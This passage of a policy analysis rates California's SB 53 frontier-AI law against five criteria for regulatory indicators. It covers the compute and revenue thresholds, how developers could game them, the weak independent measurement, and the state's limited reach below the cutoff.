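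1. **Validity.** Compare the indicator with the target in cases where someone knows both, and estimate how many true cases it misses.
2. **Control.** Find out which of the six powers over the indicator the evaluated party holds.
3. **Gaming.** Look for bunching below the cutoff, for changes when the cutoff or measuring date moves, and for reported figures that don't match independent records.
4. **Independent measurement.** Check whether someone whom the evaluated party neither chose nor paid repeats some of the measurements.
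5. **Reach.** Check whether the agency can examine a case below the cutoff, and whether it ever does.

California's SB 53 does poorly on validity, partly because there have been hardly any catastrophes to test its compute threshold against, so nobody can calculate the threshold's exclusion error. Its drafters couldn't have fixed that, but they also added a revenue test for the heavier duties, which creates an avoidable gap.

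The legislature chose both indicators and both cutoffs, and only it can change them, but the developer produces, measures and reports its own compute. The law also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The developer sets the capability thresholds in that framework itself, and it risks little by writing lenient rules. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

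Few companies have much reason to game the revenue test. A growing company is unlikely to turn away customers just to avoid publishing a safety plan, and outsiders can check its accounts. Compute is easier to game. There are too few developers for a density test, but a regulator could ask for an explanation if one developer's runs started to end just below 10^26. A developer that has already crossed the threshold stays covered, but a later model below it doesn't count as a frontier model, so the law doesn't require a report on that model.

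SB 53 is weakest on independent measurement. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Its protections for employees who report dangers may expose some problems, but only if someone speaks up. Without waiting for new chips, California could add a modest check by comparing developers' compute figures with cloud companies' billing records.

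State officials cannot apply California's law to a developer below the compute threshold, however capable its models are. The state would have to change the law first, whereas the European Commission could designate such a model as a systemic risk.
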